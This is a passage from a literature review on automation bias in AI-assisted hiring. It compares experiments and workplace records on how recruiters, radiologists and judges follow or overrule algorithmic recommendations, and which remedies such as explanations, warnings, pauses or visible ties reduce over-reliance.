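|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter A | 84% | 50% | 67% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Recruiter B | 50% | 16% | 67% | 1 | 0.5 |

A and B have the same accuracy and sensitivity, but A gives interviews to unsuitable people while B rejects half of the suitable ones.

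*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures to compare recommendation-driven tools, which give an answer for the person to accept or reject, with a hypothesis-driven tool, which gives no answer but helps the person explore the evidence. The 290 participants, recruited in the UK through Prolific, judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, including misleading ones. One group worked without AI, while the others had help that GPT-4 had generated in advance and that was right 70% of the time.

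Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion, which reflects how much evidence people needed to say yes, did. Compared with people who had no AI, it was 0.19 lower for those who got only a recommendation, 0.21 lower for those who could also explore other interpretations, and 0.34 lower for those who got a recommendation with an explanation. It was only 0.09 lower for the group that had AI but no recommendation, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.14). People were therefore readier to say yes when the AI offered an answer, and adding exploration tools did not help much. Decisions took longer without the recommendation, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 for the recommendation alone.

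People who saw recommendations had a lower criterion, but they probably still wanted more evidence than a neutral judge would, because the paper's model puts the baseline at 1.16, which is very strict. They may also have said yes more often because they sometimes followed an AI that recommended yes more often than they did. That is still influence, but it would do more harm in a hiring team that already interviews too many unsuitable people than in one that rejects almost everybody.

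Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. This is a reason to doubt that experience protects recruiters, although the participants were members of the public, not professionals.

The same formulas can describe how people treat advice. If accepting a correct recommendation counts as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm, d′ measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and c measures how reluctant they are to accept any advice. Some of the older trials provide enough figures to calculate both.

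### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If people record their own answer first, the AI's answer can't anchor it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates together with the X-rays. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the estimates and could change their answers.

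Radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgement first (p = 0.07). The difference was 11 points for less serious findings and 2 points for those that needed immediate care. If recruiters are similar, they will rely on a tool most in decisions that seem routine, such as rejecting one applicant out of 300.

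The red triangles that flagged findings had a clear effect. A triangle appeared beside a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold (55–59%) and 48% of those just above it (60–65%), a jump of 28 points. Among radiologists who judged first, the jump was 15 points. They hardly ever changed their answers after seeing the triangles, so most of their jump must have come from what they saw in the X-rays. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is a rough estimate of how much the triangle added. The cutoff between "Partial" and "Good" in a hiring tool could have the same effect.

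Radiologists who judged first rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's estimates, which was a drawback because the AI was more accurate than they were. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Measured against the majority view of at least ten other radiologists, the AI alone was right on 94% of findings, radiologists who saw its estimates at once on 91%, and those who judged first on 90%.

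For findings on which experts usually agree, the radiologists who saw the AI's advice at once went along with it 96% of the time when it was right and 38% of the time when it was wrong. Those who judged first did so 94% and 34% of the time. Sensitivity, which measures how well they separated good advice from bad, was therefore about 2.1 for those who saw the advice at once and 2.0 for those who judged first. The criterion, which is higher when people are less willing to accept advice, was −0.72 and −0.57 respectively. These are rough numbers from a few people, but there is no sign in them that judging first helped anyone spot bad advice. It seems to have made the radiologists slightly less willing to take advice of any kind.

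Judging first took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who judged first found it a nuisance to reopen a diagnosis they had finished. They found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group (p = 0.11), and rated it much lower for speeding up their work.

People choosing candidates may prefer to judge them before seeing an automated ranking. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, cite an experiment by Langer and colleagues (2021) in which people who saw the ranking before reading about the candidates felt less capable and less satisfied with their decisions than people who read first. This is evidence about acceptance, but it doesn't show whether people who read first catch more of the ranking's mistakes.

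### Forced pauses and AI on request

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three designs meant to keep people from quickly accepting an AI's suggestion, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions. One asked people for their own answer before showing the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

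The 199 participants, from Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at photos of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained each suggested replacement by its carbohydrate content and flavour. In the comparison groups, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately.

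The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The column for right suggestions is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Wait, click or own answer first | 27% | 67% | 57% |

The interruptions more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. People's sensitivity, or ability to tell good suggestions from bad, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 on the same kind of calculation as for the radiologists. But even with an interruption, they did far worse than people who had no AI on the questions the AI got wrong.

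The three interruptions did not differ significantly, but each participant tried only two designs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. If they work about equally well, a button has the advantage of taking the least time. A 30-second wait for each of 200 applicants would add 100 minutes.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between protection and acceptance, but the evidence for it is mixed. Participants found the interrupted versions more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not like or trust them significantly less, or find the task harder. The evidence for the trade-off is largely a correlation. People who liked and trusted a system more caught fewer of its mistakes, but this may be because trusting people check less whatever the design.

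The researchers also checked whether the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy it and people who don't improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient. Only those who enjoy it improved significantly at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. A recruiter who dislikes demanding thinking might therefore notice that a recommendation is wrong without finding the best alternative.

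### Explanations in a hiring task

The participants who got only 8% right when the AI was wrong saw an explanation every time. An explanation can expose a mistake by showing the faulty reasoning, but only if people check it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people form a general view of how competent the AI is and rarely examine each explanation.

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of AI advice in hiring. Across five experiments, 1,403 students and human resources employees each reviewed 16 two-page CVs for a job as head of quality management at a car company. They had a list of criteria, which half of the candidates met. Most participants also got a verdict on each candidate from an earlier screening, and 75% of these verdicts were right.

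The first two experiments compared verdicts attributed to an AI with verdicts attributed to a colleague. No difference remained after the researchers controlled for factors such as participants' attitudes to AI. The other three experiments tested explanations. The table combines participants who received explanations with those who did not.

| Participants and task | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
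|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 45 seconds per CV | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| HR employees, 45 seconds per CV | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
| Students, heatmaps, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Students, heatmaps, no time limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Students, bar charts | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

The heatmaps coloured the words that had supposedly most influenced the AI's verdict. Some participants found them overwhelming, so the last experiment used a simple bar for each criterion, green if the candidate fully met it and red if not. If the AI labelled a candidate with only green bars "unsuitable", the mistake should have been obvious.

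Neither kind of explanation significantly improved decisions. Participants who saw the bars got 74.3% right overall, compared with 72.6% for those who saw only the verdict. The bars were meant to prompt doubt, but when the advice was wrong, they made participants more confident in their decisions.

Participants followed wrong advice in 37% to 44% of cases. They would have made many of those mistakes anyway, since people without advice were wrong about 30% of the time. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 percentage points, while correct advice raised it by 3 to 8. Anyone who had accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, slightly above every group's average.

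The answers in this task were easier to check than most real screening decisions because they depended on a list of criteria. If people miss an AI's mistakes when they can check them against a list, an explanation seems even less likely to help with a vague requirement such as leadership potential. The HR employees did no better than the students, but they had only about three years of experience on average.

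Another kind of explanation might still work. But Benk and Miller's participants also lowered their criterion most when an explanation came with the recommendation, so employers shouldn't assume adding one is harmless.

### More time

Removing time pressure seems to make people better at reading CVs but no better at resisting wrong AI advice. Cecil and colleagues dropped the time limit in their fourth experiment after participants in the earlier ones had complained about it. When the advice was wrong, students with unlimited time were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for students who had 45 seconds. Accuracy among students without advice rose just as much, from 68.2% to 72.7%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 10.6 percentage points in both cases, though the exact match is partly luck because these were separate experiments with different participants.

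In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues reported more encouraging results from outside hiring. They trained 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass a course, then gave them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student to decide with an AI's help. For eight students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

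Extra time increased disagreement only where the researchers had planted a mistake, but the AI was also wrong about 7 of the other 28 students. Participants disagreed with about three of those 28 predictions (10%), so they missed at least half of the AI's own mistakes even when they had 25 seconds. The planted mistakes contradicted evidence that participants had learned to read, whereas the AI's own mistakes often involved students with misleading records, which aren't much easier to judge with more time.

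In the second experiment, with 479 people, some participants got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, so that they had more time where it seemed most useful. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the one without AI. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people with 25 seconds got 37.5% of cases right, hardly more than the 36.4% for people who always had about 18 seconds. Accuracy on these cases rose to 43.8% when the screen also stated that the AI's confidence was low. People without any AI got 61.8% of the same cases right in 25 seconds. Extra time and the label therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost when they saw the AI's wrong answer.

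The AI in these experiments was a simple statistical formula, and in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment it was simulated. People may find it harder to resist a current tool that can write a fluent paragraph about each candidate, or they may by now have learned to distrust it more.

### Warnings, responsibility and less condensed scores

Warnings are probably the easiest remedy to add, since they need only a line of text. Kupfer and colleagues tested them in hiring. Malin and colleagues almost certainly describe the same experiment, since the number of participants, the two jobs and the dashboard all match, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

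All participants got basic instructions. One group also got a warning about errors, a second got a message about their responsibility under data protection law, and a third got nothing more. Half of each group saw a single matching score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

The warning about errors made people check more by some measures. In the first task, those who read it opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 for those given basic instructions. In the second, they spent 32 seconds on applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. They scored significantly higher on 4 of the 18 measures of checking. The message about responsibility made no significant difference on any of the measures.

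Neither message improved the selections. The table shows how many of the five best applicants participants chose, on average.

| | Head of marketing | Manager of a psychosocial facility |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Message about responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |
| Single matching score | 4.17 | 4.26 |
| Three separate ratings | 4.28 | 4.43 |

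None of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, because it had about 30 people per instruction and averages were already above four out of five. Malin and colleagues found an association between the warning and better scores, but only among selections in which participants had opened details. The warning may have affected who opened them.

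People who read the warning also rated their own decisions more highly (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72), although their decisions were no better. An employer that asks recruiters whether a warning helped could therefore get a misleadingly positive answer.

Kupfer and colleagues recommend both warnings and less condensed data as ways to improve decisions. Their results support warnings as a way to get people to check more, but offer little support for splitting up the score, which mainly changed how long people stayed on the opening screen.

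Experiencing a system's mistakes may protect independent judgement better than reading about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite simulations of industrial process control in which people who had experienced system failures during training relied less on the system afterwards. They suggest building deliberate mistakes into hiring tools and pointing out the ones users miss. An employer could do this with invented applicants, so that no real candidate loses a place. Adding a second reviewer may not help, since crews in a flight simulation they cite were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

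Warnings and training, like the bias test that some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took, are meant to change how people respond to a recommendation without changing where it appears.

### Several options and visible ties

A tool can also offer several options instead of one, so that the person still has something to decide. Donahue and colleagues' model shows how this can help someone who judges independently. A prediction set is a more flexible version. It lists every option the software can't rule out at a chosen error rate, so it gets longer when the prediction is less certain.

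But several options don't help much if they all depend on the same mistake. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the AI always suggested four replacements. When it had misidentified the main source of carbohydrates, all four were for the wrong ingredient. Similarly, a recruiter might get five candidates who are all wrong for the job because the software misread the vacancy.

A ranking can show uncertainty by making near-ties visible. The prototype by Nair and colleagues does this with rank sets, an idea that they adapted from work by Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues on comparing language models. A rank set consists of the probabilities p_ij that the prototype also uses to order its list. For candidate i, the entropy of these probabilities,

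−Σ p_ij × log p_ij (summed over all ranks j),

is zero if the candidate always lands at the same rank, and grows as the probability spreads over more ranks. Across the 16 job postings, average entropy ranged from 2.67 to 3.72. If these are natural logarithms, a typical candidate's place was as uncertain as a random draw from about 14 to 41 ranks. The top candidates formed clusters.

It would be more accurate to show those clusters as ties. Someone still has to appear first on the page, so the tool could shuffle tied candidates for each recruiter to keep position bias from always favouring the same person. Nair and colleagues did not try this. They discussed their prototype with 30 recruiters, HR specialists and policymakers, but have not tested whether it changes anyone's decisions. Participants said that recruiters make all their decisions short of time, which is a problem for a display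 that requires them to look at more people. Participants also said that users would need training.

Trials outside hiring give only modest support for showing users how uncertain the AI is. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a note stating the AI's confidence worked no better than the explanation alone. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, a low-confidence label raised accuracy by about 6 points in cases where the AI had low confidence and was wrong. Both experiments concerned a single answer, whereas a recruiter who learns that 30 candidates are practically tied still has to choose five of them.

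### Remedies, evidence and costs

A dash means that none of these trials tested the remedy in that setting.

| Remedy | Evidence in hiring | Evidence elsewhere | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer before the AI's | People more satisfied with their decisions (Langer and colleagues) | Slightly less agreement with both good and bad advice (Fogliato and colleagues) | People rarely use the advice and find it less helpful |
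| Pause, AI on request or own answer first | – | 27% right instead of 8% when the AI was wrong (Buçinca and colleagues) | Some good advice lost, a more complex system, waiting time |
| More time | Better decisions overall, but wrong advice did as much harm (Cecil and colleagues) | More planted mistakes caught, no gain in overall accuracy (Rastogi and colleagues) | Longer screening |
| Explanations | No protection against wrong advice (Cecil and colleagues) | Largest drop in the evidence people required (Benk and Miller) | More confidence in decisions based on wrong advice |
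| Warning about errors | More checking, no better selections (Kupfer and colleagues) | Meeting failures in training reduced reliance (process control) | Reading time, unjustified satisfaction |
| Message about responsibility | No clear effect (Kupfer and colleagues) | – | Very little |
| Separate ratings instead of one score | No better selections (Kupfer and colleagues) | – | More time on the opening screen |
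| Evidence without a recommendation | – | Criterion close to that of people without AI, same accuracy (Benk and Miller) | About 20 seconds more per decision |
| Several options | – | Four suggestions could share one mistake (Buçinca and colleagues) | More options to compare |
| Visible uncertainty or ties | Focus group only (Nair and colleagues) | No clear gain in one trial, about 6 points on some mistakes in another | More reading, and doubt that recruiters may blame on the candidate |

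## Evidence from ranking tools in use

Records from tools used at work cover real vacancies and candidates, and the users aren't performing a task for a researcher. But employers seldom show the same candidates to different recruiters in different ways, so it is hard to tell what caused a choice. The clearest results come from companies that randomised part of what users saw, and from public agencies where a policy change or software fault altered the tool's output.

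### An optional list at Jobindex

Jobindex is Denmark's largest job portal and a recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, the software has first shown them 100 candidates that a ranking model recommends for the job. They can choose from this list or search the database themselves with keywords and filters, without any AI ranking. The search results hide candidates' names, photos and gender.

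In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Recruiters skipped the ranked list in 21,695 of them, or 37%. They may have glanced at it first, but they clearly didn't use it out of habit. In the other 37,070 jobs, they assessed at least some of the people on the list and then searched for more.

The researchers wanted to know whether women and men had the same chance of hearing from a recruiter. For each month, they calculated

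parity ratio = share of available women contacted / share of available men contacted.

A ratio of 1 means equal chances. If recruiters contacted 8 in every 1,000 available women and 10 in every 1,000 available men, the ratio would be 0.8. For comparison, the researchers calculated the same ratio for the AI's top picks. If a recruiter contacted 20 people for a job, the top picks were the first 20 on the AI's list.

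| Candidates | Jobs | Average parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI's top picks | All | 0.699 |
| AI's top picks | List used | 0.710 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | List used | 0.791 |
| Contacted through manual search alone | List skipped | 0.813 |
| Contacted in the combined process | List used | 0.854 |
| Contacted through manual search after the list | List used | 0.876 |

Women had a lower chance than men in every row, and the AI's top picks were the least equal. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model learned this from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos. Jobindex trained it on candidates' replies to recruiters, and only people a recruiter had chosen to contact could reply.

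In the jobs where recruiters used the list, the people they contacted from it were more equally balanced than the AI's top picks (a parity ratio of 0.791 compared with 0.710). We can't tell from the parity ratio whether the recruiters corrected the AI or followed its ranking closely, because the list was more balanced towards the top. The ratio was 0.659 for all 100 candidates and 0.710 for the top picks, so a recruiter who took only the first few names might have reached a ratio above 0.710 without reading any CVs.

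### Why the combined process looked fairest

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produced the fairest results. The combined process had a ratio of 0.854, compared with 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list. The paper's text gives the difference as 0.063, which is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813, but the figures in its table differ by 0.041.

Recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for, often based on how difficult the job seemed or its industry. The software produced a list for every job, whether or not anybody used it, so the lists can be compared across the two groups of jobs. The full lists of 100 had a ratio of 0.659 in the jobs where recruiters used them and 0.642 overall, which implies about 0.61 in the jobs where recruiters didn't. For the top picks, the same rough calculation gives about 0.68 in the jobs where recruiters didn't use the list, compared with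 0.71 where they did. Recruiters did not influence these lists, but the ratios still differed by 0.03 to 0.05 between the two groups, so the kind of job could explain most or all of the 0.041 difference.

Occupations differed enough for this to be possible. The ratio for contacted candidates, compared with the available CVs in each field, was 0.37 in telecommunications and 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. In childcare, where most CVs came from women, it was 0.73.

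The highest ratio, 0.876, was for people whom recruiters found by searching after they had used the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the recommendations inspired or influenced the later search. A simpler possibility is that the recruiters' judgement stayed the same, but contacting people from the list changed the pool of people left to find. For example, if 12 men and 8 women would suit a job, and the recruiter contacts 6 of the men and 2 of the women from the AI's list, 6 men and 6 women are left. If the recruiter's search then finds suitable people without regard to gender, half of them will be women, compared with 40% at the start.

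The table also roughly indicates how much recruiters relied on the list when they used it. The combined ratio of 0.854 is about three quarters of the way from 0.791 (contacted from the list) to 0.876 (contacted through the later search), so about three quarters of the contacts probably came from recruiters' own searches. This share is more direct evidence of independence than any of the parity ratios. But some people found by searching may also have been among the AI's 100, and a recruiter who has just read the list may search for more people like those on it.

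These results don't show whether recruiters contacted the right people, because Jobindex doesn't usually find out whom the employer hired. It does know how candidates replied, though an interested candidate may still be unsuitable. About 15% of candidates replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest didn't answer. Jobs with more equal gender ratios had very slightly more positive replies (a correlation of 0.067), so contacting more women did not reduce candidates' interest.

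Of the two researchers, only Kaya, who works for Jobindex, had access to the data. The company stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so the researchers often had to infer it from first names. The trends were the same when they used only the genders candidates had stated.

### Swapping neighbours at Thumbtack

Jobindex did not vary the order of its list, so its records can't show how much a candidate gained from ranking high. Thumbtack, an online marketplace for hiring professionals such as plumbers and wedding planners, did vary its order. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) describes how the company measured position bias without showing customers a random list.

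Thumbtack swapped at most one pair of results in each search. Half of the searches kept their usual order. In the other half, the software randomly chose one of 11 pairs, such as first and second or tenth and eleventh, and swapped them if the list was long enough. Thumbtack didn't fully randomise the list because that would have given customers worse results. It might also have changed their behaviour, since people who notice that an order makes no sense may stop trusting it, as the students reading altered Google results seem to have done.

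The table shows how this separates position from quality, using invented contact rates.

| | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals usually ranked first | 10% | 8% |
| Professionals usually ranked second | 5% | 4% |

An ordinary log contains mainly the 10% and the 4%, so second place appears to be worth only 40% as much as first place. The swaps fill in the other two cells. The researchers can then compare both groups of professionals in both places:

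(8 + 4) / (10 + 5) = 0.8.

Second place itself is worth 80% as much as first place, and the rest of the difference comes from the professionals in those places. To compare third place with first, the researchers multiply the ratio of second to first by the ratio of third to second. If these ratios were 0.8 and 0.9, third place would be worth 72% as much as first.

Thumbtack's results showed a large position bias, which fell most steeply over the first few places and barely changed between the eleventh and the nineteenth. But the bias was much smaller than the company had estimated from its earlier, non-randomised data. Because of this overestimate, its ranking model had been giving low-ranked professionals too much credit for each contact and high-ranked professionals too little.

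The swaps had little effect on customers. The share who contacted anyone was 0.47% lower in the half of searches with swaps, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). When Thumbtack corrected its ranking model using the new estimates, the share who contacted someone rose by 1.6%. Some of this gain may have come from other changes the company made to the model at the same time.

In other Thumbtack records, about 30% of customers who contacted exactly two professionals contacted the lower-ranked one first. Unlike the recruiter in Alvarez and colleagues' simulation, then, some customers did not stop at the first acceptable person. Even when customers had scrolled past at least ten results, contact rates fell more steeply down the list than Thumbtack's own estimate of quality did. Position may therefore have affected whom they preferred as well as whom they saw, whereas in Ursu's hotel experiment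 it had no effect on bookings after a click. But customers may not have read every result they scrolled past, and the quality estimate may have missed things they cared about.

Thumbtack's customers were mostly people looking for help with their own projects, and recruiters may use lists differently. Fabris and colleagues cite research showing that recruiters look further down a list than ordinary users, search for longer and write more complex queries. The size of Thumbtack's position bias is therefore a poor guide to hiring, but its method of swapping two neighbours in the list would work there. A swap does candidates little harm, because neighbours' scores are usually close. The method needs a lot of data, and even Thumbtack could not have measured the differences between neighbours far down the list in a reasonable time. A supplier of hiring software with thousands of customers could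 thus run such a test more easily than a single employer.

### When the log understates position bias

LinkedIn would have been wrong to adjust the position bias in its logs downward, though Thumbtack's experience might suggest that employers can do this. In *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments*, Friedberg, Yao and colleagues (2022) studied the page on which LinkedIn suggests people a member may want to connect with.

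LinkedIn regularly tests new versions of its ranking software on randomly chosen members. Some of these tests changed how the software predicted whether a suggested person would accept an invitation, or how much weight it gave to that prediction. These changes moved people up or down the page for reasons largely unrelated to how much the member wanted to invite them. Friedberg and colleagues used these movements to estimate the effect of position.

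Moving someone up one place in the list raised their chance of being invited to connect by 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on what the analysis took into account. An ordinary analysis of the same records gave only 0.5 points, even though it adjusted for how likely the member viewing the list was to invite that person. This may be because members who scroll far down often want to add many connections, which makes the lower places look better at attracting invitations than they are.

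The larger estimates depend on the assumption that the tests affected invitations only by moving people up or down. If the tests also brought up people whom members were more or less likely to invite, that could explain part of the effect. Thumbtack's direct swaps need fewer assumptions. Together, the two cases mean that an employer can't tell from an ordinary log whether the log overstates or understates the effect of position.

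### LinkedIn's test of fair ranking

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) reports a three-week trial that LinkedIn ran in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users of its Recruiter tool. Half of the users, chosen at random, saw candidates ranked by score as usual. The other half saw lists that the Det-Greedy algorithm had reordered to match the gender balance among everyone who met the search criteria.

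With the new order, each gender had at least its expected number of places at every point in the list in 95% of searches, up from 33% with the usual order. The less favoured gender's average share of the top 100 places rose from roughly 77% of its expected share to about 99%.

Recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many. LinkedIn took this as a sign that the new order hadn't made the results worse, and introduced it for all users of the tool.

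The number of messages is weak evidence of quality or independence, however, because a recruiter who has to contact 20 people will probably send about 20 messages however the candidates are ranked. The number accepted is more useful, because it suggests that the people contacted were about as interested as before. But the published results don't give the gender of the people who received the messages. Recruiters may have contacted more women because more women were near the top, or they may have scrolled further to find the same people as before. In the crowdsourced experiment by Fabris and colleagues, equal visibility did not lead to equal shortlisting, so women's share of the messages may not have risen as much as their share of the top places.

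### Adding a recommendation to a score judges already had

In most tools, a new recommendation comes with new information, so it is hard to tell which one changed people's decisions. A bail reform in Kentucky helps separate the two. Even before the reform, judges setting the conditions for release before trial could see a software prediction of whether the arrested person would miss court or be arrested again. On the scale given in the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges’ decisions about bail*, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

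In June 2011, the state added a recommendation that judges not demand money for release if the risk was low or moderate. The software calculated the scores as before. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which had no new recommendation. Decisions not to demand money rose by about 50% in the cases with the new recommendation. The increase was about 40% just below the border between moderate and high risk, where the cases on either side were most alike.

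These figures may be too high, because the reform also required judges to consider the predictions, which some may previously have ignored. To account for this, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. A comparison of the jump in judges' decisions at this border before and after the reform suggests that they had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the border between moderate and high risk. If judges had been lenient in 40 out of 100 such cases, the recommendation would raise that number to between 52 and 56.

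A second check looked at people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Judges need little help to see that these people are low risk, so the recommendation added no new information about them. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge could expect if a released person committed a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess include this incentive in their model as a penalty for departing from advice. The results fit Albright's explanation well, but judges may also have taken the recommendation as an official statement of what the state wanted, or found it easier to follow a rule than to weigh each case.

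Evidence from elections supports the role of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they soon returned to their usual behaviour. The share of released people who missed court or were arrested again hardly changed, so following the advice more often doesn't seem to have improved the judges' decisions.

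An earlier brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk assessment tools had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia, and that individual judges varied very widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. Fewer demands for money bail are compatible with little change in incarceration, because some of the defendants affected may have been able to pay for their release anyway.

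The Kentucky results suggest that a "Recommended" badge could change decisions even if it adds no information to the score, which fits McLaughlin and Spiess's warning against adding a recommendation to a score. If recruiters worry about defending a bad hire, the badge could lead them to advance candidates whose scores alone had seemed too doubtful.

### Overruling scores that were wrong

Planting errors is one of the two tests of independent judgement, but employers may hesitate to do this in decisions about real people. At a child protection hotline in the United States, the software produced similar errors by accident.

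Allegheny County in Pennsylvania receives about 15,000 child welfare calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call workers decide which reports need an investigation, and the county gave them a tool that shows a risk score. In some cases, the tool miscalculated information about a family's past contact with child welfare services, so it showed the wrong score.

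De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers changed their behaviour when the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overruling the tool could require a supervisor's approval, which suggests that they were exercising independent judgement.

They heard the call itself and could open the county's records on the family, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* says this access let them correct the mistakes, since the right information was still in the records. Similarly, a recruiter can notice that the software has misread a job title if the CV is open beside the score, but not if the score is all they see.

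The workers could have been less likely to follow wrong scores and still have missed most of the errors. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl in which people had miscalculated recommended prison sentences. Judges gave longer sentences when the recommendation was mistakenly too high and shorter ones when it was mistakenly too low.

Freedom to overrule a tool can also lead to worse decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of those judges' choices were no better than chance. The hotline's errors may have been easier to correct because they contradicted facts that the workers could look up. Bail judges were mostly disagreeing with a forecast of who would miss a court date, which no record could confirm in advance.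 Recruiters make both kinds of correction, since they can look up whether a nurse is registered but have to guess whether she will stay for three years. Their overrides may therefore deserve more trust when they are based on a fact in the file than on a doubt about the candidate's future.

### What recruiters say about ranked lists

Fabris and colleagues interviewed twelve recruiters, whose experience ranged from a handful of recruitments to more than 1,000. In half-hour online sessions, the recruiters chose the best of ten candidates for jobs as a frontend developer, a factory operative and a project manager. They had to click to see full profiles, and nobody told them that software had sorted the list.

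Four participants said that neither the order nor the candidates' backgrounds would affect their choice. One said that being at the top or bottom of the list was no reason to select or reject anyone, so it was necessary to go through the whole list in detail.

The researchers then showed the recruiters two more lists, one favouring European candidates and the other non-Europeans. They explained the difference and asked how such lists might affect recruiters. Five recruiters now stressed that position on the list has a strong influence and that recruiters have little time and attention to spare. One said that under time pressure, the first person who met the requirements would probably do.

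These answers don't necessarily conflict, because the four were talking about themselves and the five about recruiters in general. People may find it easier to notice a list's influence on their colleagues than on themselves, and influence on colleagues is also easier to admit. The researchers found these recruiters through their own professional networks, and some may have had training on discrimination, so they may have been more careful than most recruiters, or more aware of which answer sounded best.

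The recruiters' reasons for choosing candidates do show some independence from the list. Six considered the location and size of a candidate's previous employers, four preferred people who already lived near the job, and one looked first at which university each person had attended. The software had not prompted them to use any of these criteria. But independent judgement can still be unfair. Some of the criteria worked against foreign candidates, and one recruiter thought people from poorer countries would work hard for less money and insist less on their rights.

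### Where statements and records differ

Recruiters at Jobindex rarely looked at every candidate on a list in detail. For each job, they saw an average of 106 candidates in their search results, opened 24 CVs and contacted 23 people, sometimes after reading only the search result summary. They read only a summary for more than three quarters of the candidates they saw.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the recruiters in the interviews. They had ten candidates to read about, not 106, and had to choose one to put first. Recruiters at Jobindex had to find 15 to 25 people who might be interested. The summaries there also included skills, education and work experience, so a recruiter could sensibly reject a warehouse worker for an accounting job without opening the CV. The records show how much recruiters opened, but not how carefully they read.

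Records show that recruiters at Jobindex, who are often busy, skipped the AI's list in more than a third of jobs. In the rest, they seem to have found most of their candidates themselves. This is more independence than people might expect from the five recruiters' warnings about time pressure, which, taken alone, might suggest that busy recruiters would take whatever the software put first.

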